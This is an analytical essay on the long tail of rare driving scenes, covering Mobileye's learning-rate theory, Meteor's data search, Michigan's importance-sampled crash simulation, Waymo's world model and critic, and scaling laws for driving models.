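A network may be slow to learn from rare scenes even when they are in the training data. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief technology officer and chief executive, quantify how slow in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026).

Engineers usually train a network by stochastic gradient descent, which shifts the parameters slightly after each example or small batch. This method works less well when a scene has more than one right answer. At a gap in traffic, a careful driver might go or wait, but the recording shows only one choice. Even if the network already rates both as equally good, training shifts it toward what this driver did. When another driver does the opposite, training shifts it back, and these shifts cancel on average but never exactly.

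In their model, nine out of ten examples show a common scene with two equally good answers. The rest belong to many rare kinds, each with a single right answer. A rare kind that makes up a fraction p of all examples appears about pT times in T training steps. Each appearance pushes the relevant parameters in the same direction, so the signal is pT.

Meanwhile, the common scenes push at random. After T random pushes of equal size, the total is typically about √T pushes away from where it started. Each push points in some direction in a space of d dimensions, where d is the number of values that describe a scene, and only about 1/√d of it falls along the direction that matters for this rare kind. The noise is therefore √(T/d), and

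signal / noise = pT / √(T/d) = p√(Td)

The network can learn the rare kind once this ratio is about 1 or more, which takes about

T = 1/(d·p²)

steps. A kind that is ten times rarer thus takes a hundred times as long. If d is 1,000, a kind that makes up one example in a million takes a billion steps, during which the network sees it 1,000 times. A kind that makes up one in a billion takes 10^15 steps and a million sightings. Hutter's memorizing learner would need to see each of them once.

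Liu and Feng had already blamed noise from irrelevant examples for slow learning about dangerous events. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua go further and derive a learning curve. After T steps, the network has learned the kinds with p above roughly 1/√(dT). If the frequencies follow a power law, all the kinds rarer than the i-th have a combined frequency proportional to i^(1−β), and the error that remains therefore falls in proportion to

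T^(−(β−1)/(2β))

The missing mass falls as n^(−(β−1)/β), with an exponent twice as large as the noisy learner's. The memorizer has learned the kinds with frequencies above 1/n, while the noisy learner has learned only those above about 1/√n, ignoring d. Halving the exponent squares the factor by which the data must grow for a given improvement.

| Tail exponent β | Missing mass left after a doubling | Noisy learner's error left after a doubling | Data to cut the missing mass tenfold | Data to cut the noisy learner's error tenfold |
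|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 84% | 100 times as much | 10,000 times as much |
| 1.25 | 87% | 93% | 100,000 times as much | 10 billion times as much |

### The exponent that isn't Chinchilla's

With β = 1.25, the noisy learner's error falls as T^(−0.1). Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua take this as a sign that their model is realistic because, they say, the Chinchilla scaling law for language models has an exponent below 0.1. They calculate that with an exponent of 0.1, cutting the error by a factor of 100 requires 100^10, or 10^20, times as much data.

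Chinchilla's published exponents are much larger than that. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022), which introduced the law, estimates 0.34 for the number of parameters and 0.28 for the amount of data. Exponents below 0.1 come from an earlier paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020), which gives 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for data.

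The two papers fit curves to different quantities. No model can predict the next word of a text perfectly, so part of a language model's loss, the penalty for its wrong predictions, is permanent. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a curve to the whole loss, while Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the permanent part separately and fitted the curve to the rest. If the loss is 2.0 and 1.7 of it is permanent, halving the remainder reduces the total by only 7.5%, so progress looks very slow when measured by the whole loss. The error in Mobileye's model is what the network has yet to learn, so Hoffmann's exponent is the right one to compare with that model.

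With an exponent of 0.28, a hundredfold cut takes about 14 million times as much data, rather than 10^20. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), a reanalysis of Hoffmann's results, puts the data exponent at about 0.37, at which the same cut would take about 250,000 times as much data. Under Mobileye's formula, an exponent of 0.28 corresponds to a β of about 2.3, which means a much lighter tail than a β of 1.25.

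Collecting more of the same data is still a poor way to reach very low error rates, because even 250,000 times as much driving data is too much to collect. But theory and measurement no longer match closely, and that match was the main reason to believe in a tail as heavy as β = 1.25. Language models' average error in predicting words is also only a weak guide to how often a car will make a dangerous mistake.

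### What the derivation leaves out

The derivation in the appendix makes the strong assumption that each rare kind's right answer is independent of all the others, so learning one doesn't help in learning the next, as with Hutter's memorizer. Real driving scenes have far more in common, and a network that exploits this could learn much faster.

The noise estimate is also incomplete. The appendix describes an ideal network with a separate unit for each group of rare scenes. These units are off when the network processes a common scene, so training on that scene doesn't change them. As training approached this ideal, common scenes would stop disturbing what the network has learned about rare ones. The estimate applies only while the network still mixes the two, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua don't work out how long that lasts. They call their argument a rigorous proof, which is too strong.

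Noise hardly matters for less rare kinds. When p is above 1/d, the formula gives fewer than 1/p steps, but it takes about 1/p steps for even one example to appear. With d = 1,000, noise becomes the bottleneck only for kinds rarer than one in a thousand, and with a larger d, only for even rarer ones.

Mobileye has a commercial interest in the conclusion. It builds its driving systems from several components, competes with companies that rely on one large network trained end to end, and presents its own search tool as the way around the problem. This interest is a reason to check the numbers, though it doesn't make the mathematics wrong. The exponent Mobileye used makes ordinary scaling look far worse than Chinchilla's own figures do.

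The model explains well why selecting data should help. In the earlier example with d = 1,000, a kind that makes up one example in a million takes a billion steps and 1,000 sightings to learn. If engineers raise its share of the training examples to one in 10,000, learning it takes 100,000 steps and 10 sightings. It takes fewer sightings because fewer common examples come between them.

Engineers can't do this for every rare kind at once. If they set aside a tenth of the training examples for rare kinds and divide it equally, each kind gets one in 10,000 training examples when there are 1,000 kinds, but only one in 10 million when there are a million. A person or a program therefore has to choose which kinds to include.

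### Training on the worst scenario

In a companion essay, *Driving The Long Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) propose a rule for choosing. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all examples. They describe a fallen motorcyclist lying in the road, facing oncoming traffic. This situation is so rare that always getting it wrong barely raises a car's average loss. The car may still go a very long time between failures, but it will fail whenever something similar happens.

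Boosting, an older method, puts more weight on the examples a model gets wrong and trains it again. Taken to the extreme, it minimizes the loss on the single worst example. This is risky with driving data because the worst example is often mislabeled or a freak image, so the model learns from a mistake. Boosting is also limited to the examples already in the training set.

Scenario boosting looks for the worst scenario instead of the worst example:

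min over θ, max over s, of the average of ℓ(f_θ(x), y) for (x, y) drawn from G(s)

Here θ is the network's parameters, s is a scenario that can be described in words, such as "motorcycle rider head-on to traffic", and G(s) is a supply of different examples of that scenario. The loss ℓ measures how far the network's answer f_θ(x) is from the correct answer y. Averaging the loss over many examples of one scenario makes a few wrong labels matter much less, and taking the highest average finds the scenario that the network handles worst.

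The rule deliberately ignores how often a scenario occurs, but it also ignores how much harm a failure would do. The rare scenes in Mobileye's gallery include an airplane on a road and loose trash that becomes an obstacle. If the loss is equally high for a missed plastic bag and a missed child, the rule treats them alike. Engineers would have to build the difference in harm into the loss or restrict the list of scenarios. Concentrating on the worst scenario could also make the network slightly worse at ordinary ones, where a car spends nearly all its time.

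### Looking for partly hidden pedestrians

Mobileye uses an AI agent called Meteor to find the worst scenarios in millions of hours of recorded driving. A vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, has described each clip in around 120 words and scored features such as visibility and rarity. Meteor can search the clips by text, by similarity to another picture, or by conditions such as night-time and a rarity score above 6.

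The essay follows one case. Meteor examines failures of the current network and forms a hypothesis: the network may recognize people mainly by a head, torso and legs in the usual arrangement, and so give too little weight to a person whose legs or head are out of sight. It then writes five searches:

- missing body parts
- partial pedestrian body
- torso visible, no legs
- feet hidden by car hood
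- draped clothing person

Meteor runs the searches, reranks the results and keeps the most informative ones. It tests the current network on them, and if the loss is significantly higher than average, it accepts the hypothesis and passes examples to the training process. If there are too few recordings, a generator can produce more. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes one, called Genario, that can repeat a scene in darkness, rain, snow, glare or fog and move the obstacles.

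The procedure is sensible, but its test for accepting a hypothesis looks weak. Almost any system has more trouble detecting people who are partly hidden, so an above-average loss doesn't show that hidden legs are the cause. A better test would compare people of similar size and visibility, some with their legs hidden and others with an arm or shoulder hidden. Choosing the "most informative" results beforehand may also bias the test toward failures, depending on how Meteor selects them.

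The cause of a failure determines what data to collect next. If the system misses partly hidden people because they appear small in the image, adding thousands of images of people behind car hoods may fix those scenes but leave distant pedestrians as hard to detect as before.

Meteor also starts from failures visible in labelled data. If the labelling process misses the same pedestrian as the network, their outputs match and no failure appears. Software testers call this the oracle problem.

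### No before-and-after figures

Mobileye's three posts of May 2026 contain no measured results. They don't report how many of Meteor's hypotheses passed the test, or how much better the network became at detecting partly hidden pedestrians in footage it had not trained on. They also don't show whether a car using the improved network drives more safely.

The most useful missing result is a comparison between a network trained on Meteor's selection and a copy trained on the same amount of randomly chosen footage, with both tested on rare and ordinary scenes. Any network might improve with more training, so Mobileye would need the second copy to show whether Meteor's selection helps. It would also be useful to know how Meteor compares with engineers who search the same database by hand.

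Some outside evidence suggests that selection helps. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* divides driving scenes into 23 types and varies how many of each go into the training data. Adding rare scenes worked better than adding random ones, according to the summary in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026). This supports the general idea behind Tesla's triggers, but it doesn't test whether an AI agent can find the right rare scenes by itself.

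### What a search can't find

Even a known kind of object can be hard to find in recordings. In *The Long Tail of Autonomous Driving*, Mostipak describes SearchAD, a test of image search built from 11 driving datasets. Donkeys appear in 9 of its 344,966 publicly labelled frames. A person who spent a minute checking each frame would need more than 600 hours per donkey frame. Automated search is much faster, but the SearchAD paper still called its results "unsatisfactory". Mostipak works for Voxel51, which sells software for searching image collections and so benefits if readers think the problem is serious.

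Searching by label also requires someone to have thought of the label beforehand. Mostipak's example is a pedestrian wearing a trash bag in the rain. Meteor's written descriptions don't depend on a fixed list of labels, and similarity search can find scenes that resemble one known example. But a 120-word description leaves out most of what happens in a clip, and the vision-language model that writes it may omit a detail that later matters.

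Unusual combinations are harder to find than unusual objects. A search for officers directing traffic would return many clips in which nothing went wrong, and a case like Waymo's collision would be hard to spot among them unless someone already knew to look for an interrupted view.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define a reproducible error as one that the agent can name. Mobileye says Meteor doesn't look for "black swans", combinations of conditions so rare that they will practically never recur. Ignoring any single such event is reasonable, but if a fleet faces a tail like that of Koopman's second fleet, these events may together make up most of the remaining danger. In that case, Meteor can help only if one description covers many of them, as "large animal on the road" covers horses, cows and donkeys.

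A search can also only find footage that was saved. Mobileye receives daily uploads from more than 8 million vehicles, but Tesla's cars discard nearly everything that doesn't set off a trigger. One partial solution in Karpathy's patent, which works only in cars with a driver, is to save what the sensors record just after the driver switches the self-driving software off. A takeover can point to an unexpected problem that no one has identified yet, although drivers also take over for ordinary reasons such as wanting to park.

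## Simulated crashes: the Michigan experiments and Waymo's world model

A simulator can produce scenes that no car has ever recorded, and engineers can rerun them as often as they like instead of waiting for them to occur on the road.

When Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American policy institute, published *Driving to Safety* in 2016, American traffic was killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles. They calculated that a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no deadlier. Showing a 20% improvement on human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. By 2016, Google's self-driving cars had covered 1.3 million miles.

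Waymo's fleet has already driven much further than the estimated 161 million miles needed to show a 20% improvement in the rate of reported injuries. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so showing the same improvement in the death rate would take 11 billion miles. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet would need more than 50 years to drive that far.

Dangerous events are scarce in training as well as in testing, a problem Liu and Feng call the curse of rarity. It gets worse as cars improve, because a car that becomes ten times safer produces a tenth as many dangerous events per mile to learn from. In the data used to train a car to recognize objects, common examples can outnumber safety-critical ones by more than a million to one. The usual methods of rebalancing training data work for ratios of up to about a thousand to one.

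Liu and Feng also argue that rarity is the essential problem, whether or not the distribution has a long tail. That is right for a single known kind of event, because the amount of driving needed to encounter it depends only on its own rate. But the shape of the tail still determines the combined danger from all the kinds of event not yet encountered, and therefore how much driving a simulator could save.

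### Counting a crash as a fraction of a crash

Suppose a dangerous event happens once in a million miles, and engineers want to measure its rate. The standard error in a count of N independent events is about √N, so measuring the rate with a standard error of 10% takes 100 events, or about 100 million miles of driving.

Suppose a simulator makes the event 10,000 times as frequent, or once in 100 miles. It produces 100 events in 10,000 miles. If each counts as 1/10,000 of an event, the total is 0.01 events in 10,000 miles, which is again one per million miles. The standard error is still about 10%, and the test is 10,000 times shorter. Statisticians call this method importance sampling.

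The weight of 1/10,000 comes from comparing two probabilities. If real drivers cut in dangerously at a certain moment once in 100,000 times, and the simulator makes them do it once in ten, a crash that follows counts as 0.00001/0.1, or 1/10,000. In general,

crash rate ≈ (1/n) Σ C(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where xᵢ is the i-th of n simulated drives and C(xᵢ) is 1 if it ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. P is the probability of that drive in ordinary traffic, and q is its probability in the simulator.

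The method requires every drive that could end in a crash in ordinary traffic to have some chance of occurring in the simulator. If the simulator can never produce a certain kind of crash, the estimate leaves it out, and more simulation won't reveal the omission.

Long drives are also difficult because they contain many decisions, whose weights multiply. Suppose the simulator alters 100 decisions, and each gets a weight of 1.5 half the time and 0.5 the other half. The average weight of a drive is still 1, but its variance is about five billion, so a few rare drives with very large weights would determine the result. For this reason, most earlier uses of importance sampling were limited to short, simple scenes.

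### Training traffic to cause crashes

A group at the University of Michigan reduced this problem by changing only a small fraction of the cars' decisions. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues simulated traffic that follows patterns from recorded human driving. At selected moments, a neural network can make one of the surrounding cars do something dangerous. All other decisions keep their natural probabilities, so their weights are 1.

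The network learns by trying actions and receiving rewards or penalties, a method called reinforcement learning. It can learn very little from most moments of a drive, because nothing any car does then could cause a crash. The researchers therefore estimate the risk of a crash within about the next second for each moment, discard the harmless moments and join the rest together. Mcity, the university's test centre, gives the example of keeping a moment when another driver runs a red light.

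Joining the moments matters because a crash can have causes several seconds apart. In one simulated crash, a car cut in and forced the tested car to brake, and 2.8 seconds later a car behind used the opening to change lanes. Removing the 28 uninformative time steps in between made it easier for the network to connect the crash to the cut-in.

In a preliminary experiment, a network controlled the eight cars nearest the tested car and received a reward only when the tested car crashed. Dense reinforcement learning discarded 99.3% of the time steps, and the network learned to cause crashes. An otherwise identical network that trained on all the steps made no progress.

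A network trained simply to cause crashes may produce bizarre ones, such as three cars working together to surround the tested car. To measure a crash rate, the researchers instead trained the network to reduce the variance of the weighted estimate, which favors the crashes that contribute most to the rate in ordinary traffic. Even then, one standard training method produced more and more crashes while underestimating their true rate, so they used a different method. A rising number of simulated crashes is therefore poor evidence that a test environment works well.

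Feng and colleagues compared how many test drives each method needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Setting | Drives in ordinary traffic | Drives in trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m per drive | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km per drive | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
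| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on the Mcity urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On the two-lane highway, crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent in the trained traffic, but the test was only 2,100 times shorter because it required more crashes to reach the chosen precision. It took about 290, compared with about 30 in ordinary traffic, since some crashes in the trained traffic were weighted much more heavily than others.

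To check the result, the researchers also simulated 234 million drives in ordinary traffic. At the crash rate they report, those drives contained only about 37 crashes. That is enough to check the overall rate but provides only a weak check on any single type of crash.

For the track tests, the Michigan researchers used a Lincoln running open-source driving software. The car drove on real roads closed to traffic while a computer added virtual cars to what it perceived, so it could "crash" without hitting anything. The figure of 25 million ordinary tests must come from a calculation, because nobody drove that many on a track. The speed-up of 10^5 is therefore less certain than the speed-ups of about 10^3 in simulation.

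If similar speed-ups applied to deaths, RAND's 11 billion miles would fall to between 110,000 and 11 million. But the experiments varied only the road layout and the movements of surrounding vehicles. They did not vary the weather, the signs or temporary changes to the road, so they could not have exposed the trouble Waymo's cars had with floods and closed lanes.

Feng and colleagues also use "unbiased" narrowly, to mean that the trained traffic gives the same crash rate on average as their ordinary simulated traffic. Whether that rate matches the one on real roads depends on how well the simulation reproduces human driving.

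### Elephants, tornadoes and other road users

Waymo's simulator also has to produce what the car's sensors would record. In February 2026 the company introduced a world model, a neural network that generates how a scene continues given what the car does. According to Waymo (2026), the company adapted Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained the model further to generate both camera images and lidar readings, which measure distance with laser light.

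Because much of its training came from other people's videos, the model can generate events that Waymo's fleet has never recorded. The published examples include a tornado, a lion, an elephant, a tumbleweed the size of a car and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. Engineers can request such a scene in words, or take a recorded one and change the weather, the traffic lights or the behaviour of other road users. They can also change what the Waymo car did, for example to test whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of giving way.

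A replay of recorded data can't answer that question, because the other cars only repeat what they did in the recording. If the tested car brakes earlier this time, the car behind may drive through it. In closed-loop simulation, the car behind can brake or change lanes. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes one such loop. The driving software sends its steering, throttle and brake commands to a program that updates the positions of everything in the scene. A world model then generates the next camera images from those positions, and the driving software responds with new commands.

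A world model can also simulate a drive that leaves the recorded route. Older methods reconstruct the scene from recordings, and the images break down when the car goes somewhere the cameras didn't capture. Waymo says its model keeps the scene realistic and consistent there. But the model has to generate whatever is missing from the recording, so it may show a convincing parked van where there was really an empty driveway.

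Waymo's evidence that its simulations are realistic consists of sample videos and interactive scenes, with no measurements. Waymo considers simulations made from ordinary dashcam footage the most realistic because they start from real events, which suggests that scenes generated entirely from a written request are less reliable. Simulated lidar readings of a Waymo car meeting an elephant, for example, are hard to check directly because no one has published real ones.

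Waymo has good indirect ways to check its world model. It could train the model without any recordings of, say, horses, have it generate horses, and compare them with the real recordings. It could also replay real encounters in the world model and see whether the driving software makes the same decisions as it did on the road. Waymo may well run tests like these, but it reports none in the announcement.

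### Who marks the simulated driving?

Tens of billions of simulated miles are too many for people to watch. Waymo's critic, the automated system that identifies poor driving on the road, also reviews the simulated driving. According to Waymo, it checks for smooth turns and comfortable braking as well as safety and obedience to traffic law.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two cycles of improvement. In the faster one, the driving software practises in the simulator and receives rewards or penalties, and the critic helps judge its actions. The slower one starts when the critic flags a poor decision made on real roads. Waymo generates better alternatives as training data, then uses the critic to check in the simulator that the improved software has fixed the problem. Waymo assesses the software's safety separately before releasing it.

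This makes good use of each real failure, because one bad merge can become thousands of practice merges. However, Waymo builds the driving software, the simulator and the critic from the same underlying AI model. If that model has learned something false about how cyclists behave, the simulator may reproduce the error, the driving software may rely on it, and the critic may fail to detect it.

Waymo has some protection against this. A separate system in each car checks planned movements against the laws of physics and traffic rules, and riders and local communities report problems. Their reports are especially useful because they don't depend on the shared model. The June 2026 freeway update presumably went through the simulator and the critic too, but cars entered closed lanes again that autumn.

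### Where the frequencies come from

Engineers can use a simulator to find failures without knowing how common each situation is. If a simulated car hits a fallen motorcyclist, they have something to fix. Measuring safety does require knowing this, because each simulated crash must be weighted partly by how often the event happens in real driving.

The earlier 10,000-mile test assumed that engineers already knew that frequency. If they had estimated it from only four real events, their estimate would have a standard error of about 50%, and no number of simulated miles could reduce that error. Real data still saves a great deal of work, because researchers can measure how often human drivers cut in dangerously by recording ordinary traffic, without a robotaxi present, and reuse the result to test every new version of the software.

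The Michigan approach has since changed to address this problem. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) acknowledges that simulated traffic can look realistic in normal driving and still produce dangerous events at the wrong rate. It therefore adds models of human error, such as running red lights, and adjusts their probabilities until the mix of simulated crashes resembles the real one. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) compares simulated crashes at Mcity with Michigan crash records from 2016 to 2021 and finds that the simulated crashes closely match those in Ann Arbor in type and road layout.

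If the researchers adjusted the simulator to the same records, they built in much of this agreement. Predicting crashes in a city whose data they had not used would be a harder test. Official records are also incomplete, and Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that the records miss about a quarter of injuries.

A simulator can also produce the right mix of crashes but unrealistic behaviour in the seconds before each one. Real drivers brake and swerve in many different ways when a crash is near, as *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) points out, and existing simulations get both the behaviour and the movements wrong. That matters because a robotaxi may avoid a collision only if the other driver brakes too. *TRACE* (2026) uses NHTSA's crash reports to rebuild collisions in a simulator. This avoids waiting for rare events, but the reports contain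 only crashes that have already happened.

### A formula for sudden moves

In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to get realistic crash rates without adjusting the simulator to match crash records. They trained a network to predict each vehicle's acceleration a fifth of a second ahead, along with the standard deviation, which measures how far the real acceleration typically strays from the prediction. They then looked at how often the real acceleration was far from the prediction.

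Many simulators assume that such misses follow a bell curve, on which fewer than one in a million exceeds five standard deviations. In recordings from the United States, Europe and China, misses that large were on average about 70,000 times as common as that. Chen and colleagues found that a different formula fits much better:

δ = (1 + s/a)^(1/k)

Here δ is the share of misses larger than s standard deviations, a is a positive scale, and k is a negative number that sets how heavy the tail is. With a = 5 and k = −0.21, about the average for human drivers, one miss in 27 exceeds five standard deviations. This tail describes the size of a sudden move, so k is not directly related to β, which describes how many rare kinds of situation there are.

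Part of the contrast with the bell curve is probably an artefact. In any set of numbers, at most 4% can lie more than five standard deviations from the average. But for one dataset, the fitted formula puts about a fifth of the misses beyond five predicted standard deviations. The network's predictions for that dataset must have been poor, most likely because it underestimated ordinary variation, which makes any tail look heavier.

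The researchers then let simulated cars interact. With the bell curve, human-driven cars had no crashes in 35.3 million miles, although about 70 would have been realistic. With the new formula, they had 3.1 crashes per million miles, compared with about 2 in reality. Simulated self-driving cars had 1.3 crashes per million miles, compared with 0.6 to 1.0 in reality.

These rates are about the right size, which Chen and colleagues say few simulators achieve from driving data alone. But the published test statistics imply that the result for human drivers is based on only about four simulated crashes, which is compatible with a true simulated rate anywhere from about 0.8 to 8 per million miles. The result is convincing evidence against the bell curve, but much weaker evidence that the new formula gives the right rate.

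### When the driver learns the simulator's mistakes

A simulator that gets the frequency of events wrong can mislead engineers, and one whose drivers react unrealistically can also train the car's software to drive unsafely. Suppose real drivers fail to make room for a merging car once in 100 times, but simulated drivers fail only once in 10,000. Software trained in this simulator may learn to force its way into traffic, because doing so almost always works there.

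The software can also become too cautious. If it practises in traffic where dangerous moves are thousands of times too common, and its training doesn't correct for that, it may learn to brake whenever another car comes near. Liu and Feng warn that an inaccurate simulation can mislead developers by making a car seem safer or more dangerous than it is.

The simulator is most needed for rare situations, where its accuracy is also hardest to check. Engineers would soon notice a mistake in how it simulates ordinary merging, since cars merge constantly on real roads, but a mistake in how it simulates people's reactions to a wrong-way truck could last for years because there are so few real cases for comparison.

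Waymo says that no amount of simulation can replicate what its cars encounter when driving fully autonomously. In a list of lessons from August 2026, it added that simulations may "unconsciously smooth over" new situations. Waymo has an interest in stressing the value of road miles because it has more driverless miles than its American competitors. But it also has an unusually large simulator, which gives the admission some credibility.

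### How much driving a simulator can replace

Even an incomplete simulator could replace a lot of driving, and more when the tail is heavier. Suppose a maker simulates and fixes situations that account for 90% of the missing mass. Surprises on the road become ten times rarer. Achieving the same reduction through driving alone would take 100 times as many miles with β = 2 and 100,000 times as many with β = 1.25.

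Nobody knows whether 90% is realistic, but a world model can learn from far more driving than one fleet will ever do. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, about 11,000 times Waymo's total at the end of June 2026. An event that happens once in a billion miles therefore happens about 3,000 times a year on American roads. If the model trains on video of one in 100 of those events, it gets 30 examples a year, whereas Waymo's fleet would encounter one about every five years.

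Videos of human traffic are less helpful for problems that only robotaxis have. They don't show hundreds of cars requesting remote help at once, or a software update that makes cars drive past stopped school buses. Engineers can simulate both, but a person or program has to come up with these scenarios first, and they are harder to think of than an elephant in the road.

A maker must also use the scenes it can generate. Waymo's February examples of simulated scenes included a flooded street. In April, one of its cars slowed for deep water but drove on. Waymo has not said whether it had trained the car's software on such scenes by then, or whether the simulated water was realistic enough to help.

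The situations missing from the simulator still have to turn up on the road. If simulation removes 90% of the missing mass and its coverage then stays the same, the remaining tenth shrinks as slowly as before with each doubling of road miles. To make surprises another ten times rarer without the extra driving, the maker must raise the simulator's coverage from 90% to 99%.

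## Driving models that reason about unfamiliar scenes

Ed Olson, who runs the robotaxi company May Mobility, doubts that engineers can prepare a car for every scene. In February 2026 he told Tech Brew that engineers treat edge cases like Pokémon, as if a car will be safe once they have collected the whole set. There are so many rare situations, he said, that cars keep encountering new ones. A 16-year-old who has just finished driving lessons has seen very few of them but can reason out what to do. Olson expects a car that learns by rote to need hundreds of millions of miles of data, and one that understands how people behave to need far less.

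A 16-year-old learning to drive already knows a lot from years around people and traffic. They know, for example, that a child may run after a ball that rolls into the road. Even so, teenagers crash much more often per mile than experienced drivers, so general knowledge doesn't fully replace practice.

In the discovery model, let q be the chance that a car fails the first time it meets a new kind of situation. New kinds then cause failures at a rate of

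q · M(n)

where M(n) is the missing mass. Hutter's memorizing learner has a q of 1. Olson's argument is that a car with enough general knowledge can have a very small q, in which case a heavy tail would do little harm. Unlike the missing mass, q can also fall without any extra driving, for example when engineers start from a better general model.

### Borrowing knowledge from the web

Suppose a police officer is directing traffic with hand signals, and no driving recording in a car's training data shows this. A vision-language model may still recognize a raised palm as a signal to stop, because it has learned from huge numbers of web images and the text around them, including news photographs, film stills and driving manuals. Engineers then train the model further on recorded driving, which contains many stops for red lights, pedestrians and barriers. If the model connects the meaning of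 the gesture with what it learned about stopping, it can brake for the officer without a recorded example of a car doing so.

A vision-language-action model outputs a driving path as well as words. Some of these models write out their reasoning, such as "the officer is holding back my lane, so I should stop", before producing the path.

Waymo's example of a scene that calls for vision-language models is an officer giving hand signals at a collision. But understanding the gesture is only part of the task. In the case behind Waymo's November recall, the car obeyed the officer until something blocked its view.

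General models are also poor at judging where things are. *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on driving scenes. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 69% of the multiple-choice questions about geometry correctly, but when it had to give an object's position, it came close enough only 2.4% of the time. Web data may not teach a model how far away an officer is, even if it teaches the model what the officer wants. After training on driving scenes, an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, improved from 0.1% to 46% on positions.

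### When a learner has to memorize

A theorem in Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) seems to favour the collectors. Feldman says that a learner memorizes a training example if it gets the example right after training on it but would probably get it wrong otherwise. The theorem shows that when the data has a long tail, a learner often cannot come close to the best possible accuracy without memorizing examples that appeared only once, even though such an example may be a fluke.

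A kind of example seen once in n examples typically has a frequency of around 1/n, so it is likely to come up again. Getting one such kind wrong adds only about 1/n to the error rate, but a long-tailed dataset contains a great many of them. According to the theorem, a learner's expected error exceeds the best achievable error by at least the expected number of once-seen examples it gets wrong, multiplied by the average frequency of such kinds.

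The formulas for the discovery curve show how large this cost is. The chance that kind i appears exactly once is about pᵢn e^(−pᵢn), so the kinds seen once have a combined rate of

n Σ pᵢ² e^(−pᵢn)

This is n times the rate at which the missing mass is falling. For a power law, it equals (1 − 1/β) · M(n), which is half the missing mass when β = 2 and a fifth when β = 1.25. The invented fleet met 1,000 kinds of edge case in 100 million miles, with β = 2. About 500 of those kinds appeared once, and new kinds still turn up 5 times per million miles. If the fleet failed to learn from those 500 kinds, it would have another 2.5 failures per million miles.

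The theorem requires a good learner to get these examples right, but the learner has to memorize them only if it could not infer the answer from the rest of its data. A learner that has seen many loose cows may brake correctly for a loose horse even if the only horse example is removed from its data. The argument for memorizing is therefore strong only when rare kinds have little in common, which Mobileye's estimate of learning rates also assumes.

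Feldman and Olson can both be right. Hand signals may appear once in a fleet's recordings and a million times on the web, so they aren't rare for a model that has learned from both. But a problem that only robotaxis have is rare in both. The theorem also doesn't determine how well a model handles kinds that appear in neither. A model can only guess at those unless they resemble something it knows, so researchers have to measure q in experiments.

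### More data and larger models

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) tested how Waymo's driving models improve with scale. The study used 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers to train 84 models, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters. The models received the positions of nearby road users, the layout of the road and the state of the traffic lights, and predicted how everyone would move over the next 11 seconds. They received no images and had no knowledge from the web.

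Prediction error fell roughly as a power of the computing used for training. The best model size grew as the 0.63 power of computing and the best amount of data as the 0.44 power, so with ten times the computing, the best model would be about 4.3 times as large and trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. For the same computing, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model. The researchers suspect this is partly because driving models need more data to capture the less common ways people drive.

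Waymo then let the models drive in 30-second simulations, in which some of the other road users reacted to the car. Failures also fell as a power of computing, toward a minimum estimated from the fit. This is encouraging because Zheng and colleagues had found no power law once a model's choices affected what happened next. But Waymo counted a scene as a failure if the car collided or if it made much more or much less progress than the human driver, so a model could improve its score a lot by hesitating less while colliding about as often.

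The study also didn't separate kinds of situation that were in the training data from kinds that weren't. Its curves show that larger models trained on more data drive more like people on average. This is good evidence against an early ceiling, but the curves can't be used to estimate q.

### How rare are the rare scenes?

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a test published by Waymo that consists entirely of unusual scenes, such as a flock of birds in the road or a falling scooter. It contains 4,021 clips of 20 seconds each. In one set of logs covering 6.4 million miles, an automated search kept 6,888 miles, and people judged about 30% of what it found to be truly unusual, which leaves 0.03% of the driving. Waymo's web page for the associated competition, *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, gives a figure ten times lower, which is inconsistent with the mileage.

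At 25 miles per hour, a 20-second scene covers about a seventh of a mile. If the selected miles consist of scenes that long, one occurs roughly every 430 miles, and Waymo's fleet would encounter more than 9,000 a week. Some individual scenes are surely much rarer than that, but the collection as a whole is far more common than the once-in-a-billion-miles events that a fleet has never encountered.

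A competing model receives camera images, the car's recent movements and a rough direction, and predicts the car's path for the next five seconds. For each scene, people rated three possible paths from 0 to 10. A prediction within a permitted margin of one of these paths gets that path's rating. Outside the margin, the score falls quickly, but never below 4. The final score is an average over 11 categories, including construction, cyclists and debris.

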